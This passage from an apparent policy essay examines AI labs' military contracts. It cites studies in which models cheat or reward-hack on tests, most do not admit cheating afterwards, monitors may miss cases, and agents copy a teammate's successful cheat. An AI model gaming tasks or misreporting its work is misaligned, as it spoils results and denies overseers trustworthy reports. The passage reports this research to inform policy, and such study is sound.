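| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Yes |

The Pentagon has agreements with the makers of both the best and the worst models in the table, although it has not said which versions it uses. The choice of model probably matters more than the choice of company, because Google's best result in the table is nearly eight times better than its worst.

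Even a low rate of cheating adds up over a long job. If an agent did 20 tasks like those in the test, with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once about 15 per cent of the time. With a 4.1 per cent chance, it would do so 57 per cent of the time. Warren cites the Pentagon's claim that its staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months.

But a test like this probably contains more temptations than a normal working day, so 0.8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of a ministry's work that GPT-6.2 Astra would spoil. The test also leaves out secret data, enemy deception and commanders under time pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute has looked for cheating in its cyber tests, which are closer to military work. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1 per cent for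 GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. Most models did not admit to cheating afterwards. The institute treats its figures as minimums, because the AI monitor that reads the records may miss some cases.

Groups of agents may pose a greater risk than single agents. The Pentagon has a project called Agent Network for planning campaigns and managing battles. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A ministry that catches one bad result may need to restart the whole team of agents, because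 the others have already seen it.

Supporters of military AI answer that a person checks the model's work, but whether that is enough depends on how much time the person has. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the military used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, or about 342 a day. Spending half an hour on each would take 22 people working eight-hour shifts, which an army could easily staff. But outsiders don't know whether the reviewers had half an hour or two minutes per target, or what evidence they saw.

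The argument about reliability is also the one most likely to weaken over time. A model that is too unreliable for a task in 2026 may be good enough by 2028. Officers make mistakes too, and if an officer working with a model makes fewer than an officer alone, keeping the model out could lead to more deaths. A ministry can find this out only by testing, and it will learn more if the lab helps.

### Suppliers that compete on terms

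A lab that insists on strict limits may lose the sale to one that doesn't. President Trump banned Claude on 27 February 2026, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Google signed its own in April. OpenAI has published parts of its contract, while Google's terms are known from news reports.

| | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
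|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned, even where lawful | Banned, with wording tied to existing law | The system "should not" be used for it |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal use without human oversight | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | The system "should not" be used without appropriate human control |
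| What the company can do about a breach | Nothing on a classified copy | Runs and updates its own filters | Has no veto over lawful operations |

*Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deal that gives OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field, and the company runs filters that it says let it verify that nobody crosses its limits. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, yet it accepted a deal that lets OpenAI change the filters around its models.

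OpenAI's limits are weaker as written. The Decoder argues that "all lawful purposes" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If the Pentagon rewrote its directive so that some weapons no longer needed a human decision, the clause on autonomous weapons would cover less, even though the contract hadn't changed. In early March OpenAI said it had added wording against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government buys. That wording would directly address the protest example, as long as the Pentagon interprets it as OpenAI does.

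OpenAI does not accept that it undercut Anthropic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the company said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and opposed the designation of Anthropic. OpenAI also has a third limit that Anthropic had not made an issue of. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* quotes it as a ban on "high-stakes automated decisions", such as a system that scores citizens.

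An example with invented numbers illustrates the pressure on suppliers to drop their limits. Two labs compete for a contract worth 10, and each values keeping its limits at 4, for the sake of its reputation and its staff's loyalty. If both keep their limits, they share the contract and each gets 5 + 4 = 9. If only one drops them, it wins the whole contract and gets 10, while its rival gets 4. If both drop them, each gets 5. Each lab gains 1 by dropping its limits whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with 5 instead of 9.

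The result reverses if a lab values its limits at more than 5. That could easily be true of real labs, for which $100 million a year is a small contract. OpenAI and Google signed anyway, so they presumably had reasons beyond the price. They may want larger contracts later or fear being treated like Anthropic. They may also believe in the work, as OpenAI says it wants the people defending the country to have the best tools.

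The Pentagon would say that competition is working as it should, since a buyer with several suppliers does not have to accept one company's veto. If the labs agreed among themselves to refuse certain terms, they might break antitrust law, and a group of companies would be setting military policy.

Much of this rests on partial information because the Pentagon has not published the full text of any of its eight agreements for classified networks. Warren asked whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether any company got narrower language that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic. If one did, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was as much about the company itself as about its limits on the use of its models.

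### Dependence in both directions

A lab that the military relies on may become hard to regulate. Suppose a civilian agency found in 2028 that a model cheated in dangerous ways and wanted it withdrawn. If the Pentagon relied on that model for much of its planning, the defence secretary would probably ask for an exemption, like the six months the Pentagon got to phase out Claude.

When a defence supplier is hard to replace, punishing it also harms the government. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop its criminal case against Boeing over two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner. A conviction could have barred Boeing from federal contracts, which would have been a serious problem for the Air Force, though there is no public evidence that this decided the case. Toh and Mullins point out that defence firms merged into a handful of giants after the Cold War, and that costs did not fall.

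So far, AI labs have had little of this protection. The government banned Anthropic while Claude was the main language model on its classified networks, and restricted the company's newest models in June. The Pentagon led the first action and did not publicly oppose the second, so neither shows what would happen if a regulator wanted to act and the Pentagon objected.

Dependence can also change the lab. A company that earns billions from the military has a reason to lobby against limits on military work. Staff with clearances can't discuss the classified information they see, so a lab may know about a dangerous failure and be unable to warn outside researchers. Anthropic publicised its dispute with the Pentagon when it had little defence revenue to lose.

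Military demand could also speed up a race between countries. When one country puts AI into its forces, its rivals can't easily tell whether the purpose is defence or attack, so they hurry to do the same. Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon would "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Moving that fast leaves less time for the testing needed in light of Payne's and Gray Swan's results.

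Military contracts are too small to explain how fast labs are developing new models. The labs' commercial customers pay far more, and would keep paying if every lab refused defence work. The $55 billion request for autonomous systems is large enough to matter, although most of it would presumably go to drones and other weapons rather than language models. A lab that leaves defence may slightly slow the military's use of AI without slowing AI development.

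### Four positions in between

Most critics would accept labs doing military work under certain conditions, but these conditions differ in whose options they protect.

| Position | Options for the state | Options for the lab | Options for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set by statute | Gives up the banned uses until Congress changes the law | Can keep its limits without losing sales to rivals | Can read the limits and vote on them |
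| Limits written into contracts | Can look for another supplier for the banned uses | Keeps its terms until the buyer replaces it | Usually can't read them |
| Some tasks only | Keeps the lab for those tasks | Can add or drop tasks as evidence changes | Depends on whether anyone publishes the list |
| A right to leave without punishment | Has to keep a replacement ready | Can join without being trapped | Is more likely to hear a supplier's objections |

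A statute solves the problem of labs undercutting each other, because every supplier faces the same rule. Sanders and Schneier, who favour this approach, also want stronger legal protection for companies that sell to the government. The main drawback is that the state might need to use AI in a banned way in an emergency. But Congress can move quickly when it has to, as it did when it authorised the use of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

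In normal times Congress is much slower. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it and it expired. A 2023 bill to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons also failed to become law. Instead, in December 2024, Congress adopted only a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the principle of human control over nuclear weapons.

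Congress also needs to know what it is regulating. Warren's letter of 6 July asked for the full text of all eight agreements and for answers by 20 July, in unclassified form where possible. She asked whether the Pentagon planned to change its directive on autonomous weapons, whether it used AI to select targets, and how it checked the results. She also asked about purchased location data, the analysis of bulk data on Americans, how the Pentagon compared the accuracy of different companies' models, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. A single senator can't force the Pentagon to answer, because that takes a committee, where the majority party decides.

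Contracts are faster than laws because a lab and a ministry can agree on a limit in weeks and revise it when the technology changes. But nobody outside the two parties can check these contracts. Fudan University suggests rules that neither the company nor the military could change alone, which would require review before use, automatic records and investigations afterwards. The Pentagon's inspector general could read such records without giving the supplier any say over operations. Officers would remain free to act but would know that they might later have to explain their decisions.

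Taking on only some tasks suits a lab that is unsure how reliable its model is. It could start with checking software for flaws, where staff can verify each result, and move on to planning once the tests improve.

It is hard to separate one military task from another. If a lab agrees only to translate intercepted messages, the military may still use the translations to choose whom to bomb. Fudan University cites research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that one weapon system may contain several AI components, for jobs as different as navigation and predicting repairs. Restricting a lab to certain tasks works best when each task has its own software and network. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce inside Maven, where the same model may help with both supplies and targeting.

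The last position is that the Pentagon may stop buying from a lab that refuses its terms, but may not punish the lab for refusing or for explaining why. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which five groups including the libertarian Cato Institute filed to support Anthropic, argues that decisions about how a model talks and what it refuses are a form of speech. On that view, demanding that Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards meant demanding that it change what it expresses. This argument seems more convincing for a chatbot that discusses politics than for a model that sorts radar images. The groups also argue that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, a claim that doesn't depend on whether those decisions are speech.

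A right to leave would protect the military too if the contract also required the supplier to give notice and help with the move, because it could not then disappear in the middle of an operation.

Punishing labs that leave can also deter potential suppliers that the state never hears from. Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year and could get another $100 million a year from the Pentagon. If a dispute might cost it a tenth of its other business, or $2 billion, a 5 per cent chance of a dispute each year would create an expected loss equal to the contract's full value. The eight companies that signed in May evidently thought the risk was smaller, perhaps because they did not expect to refuse any request.
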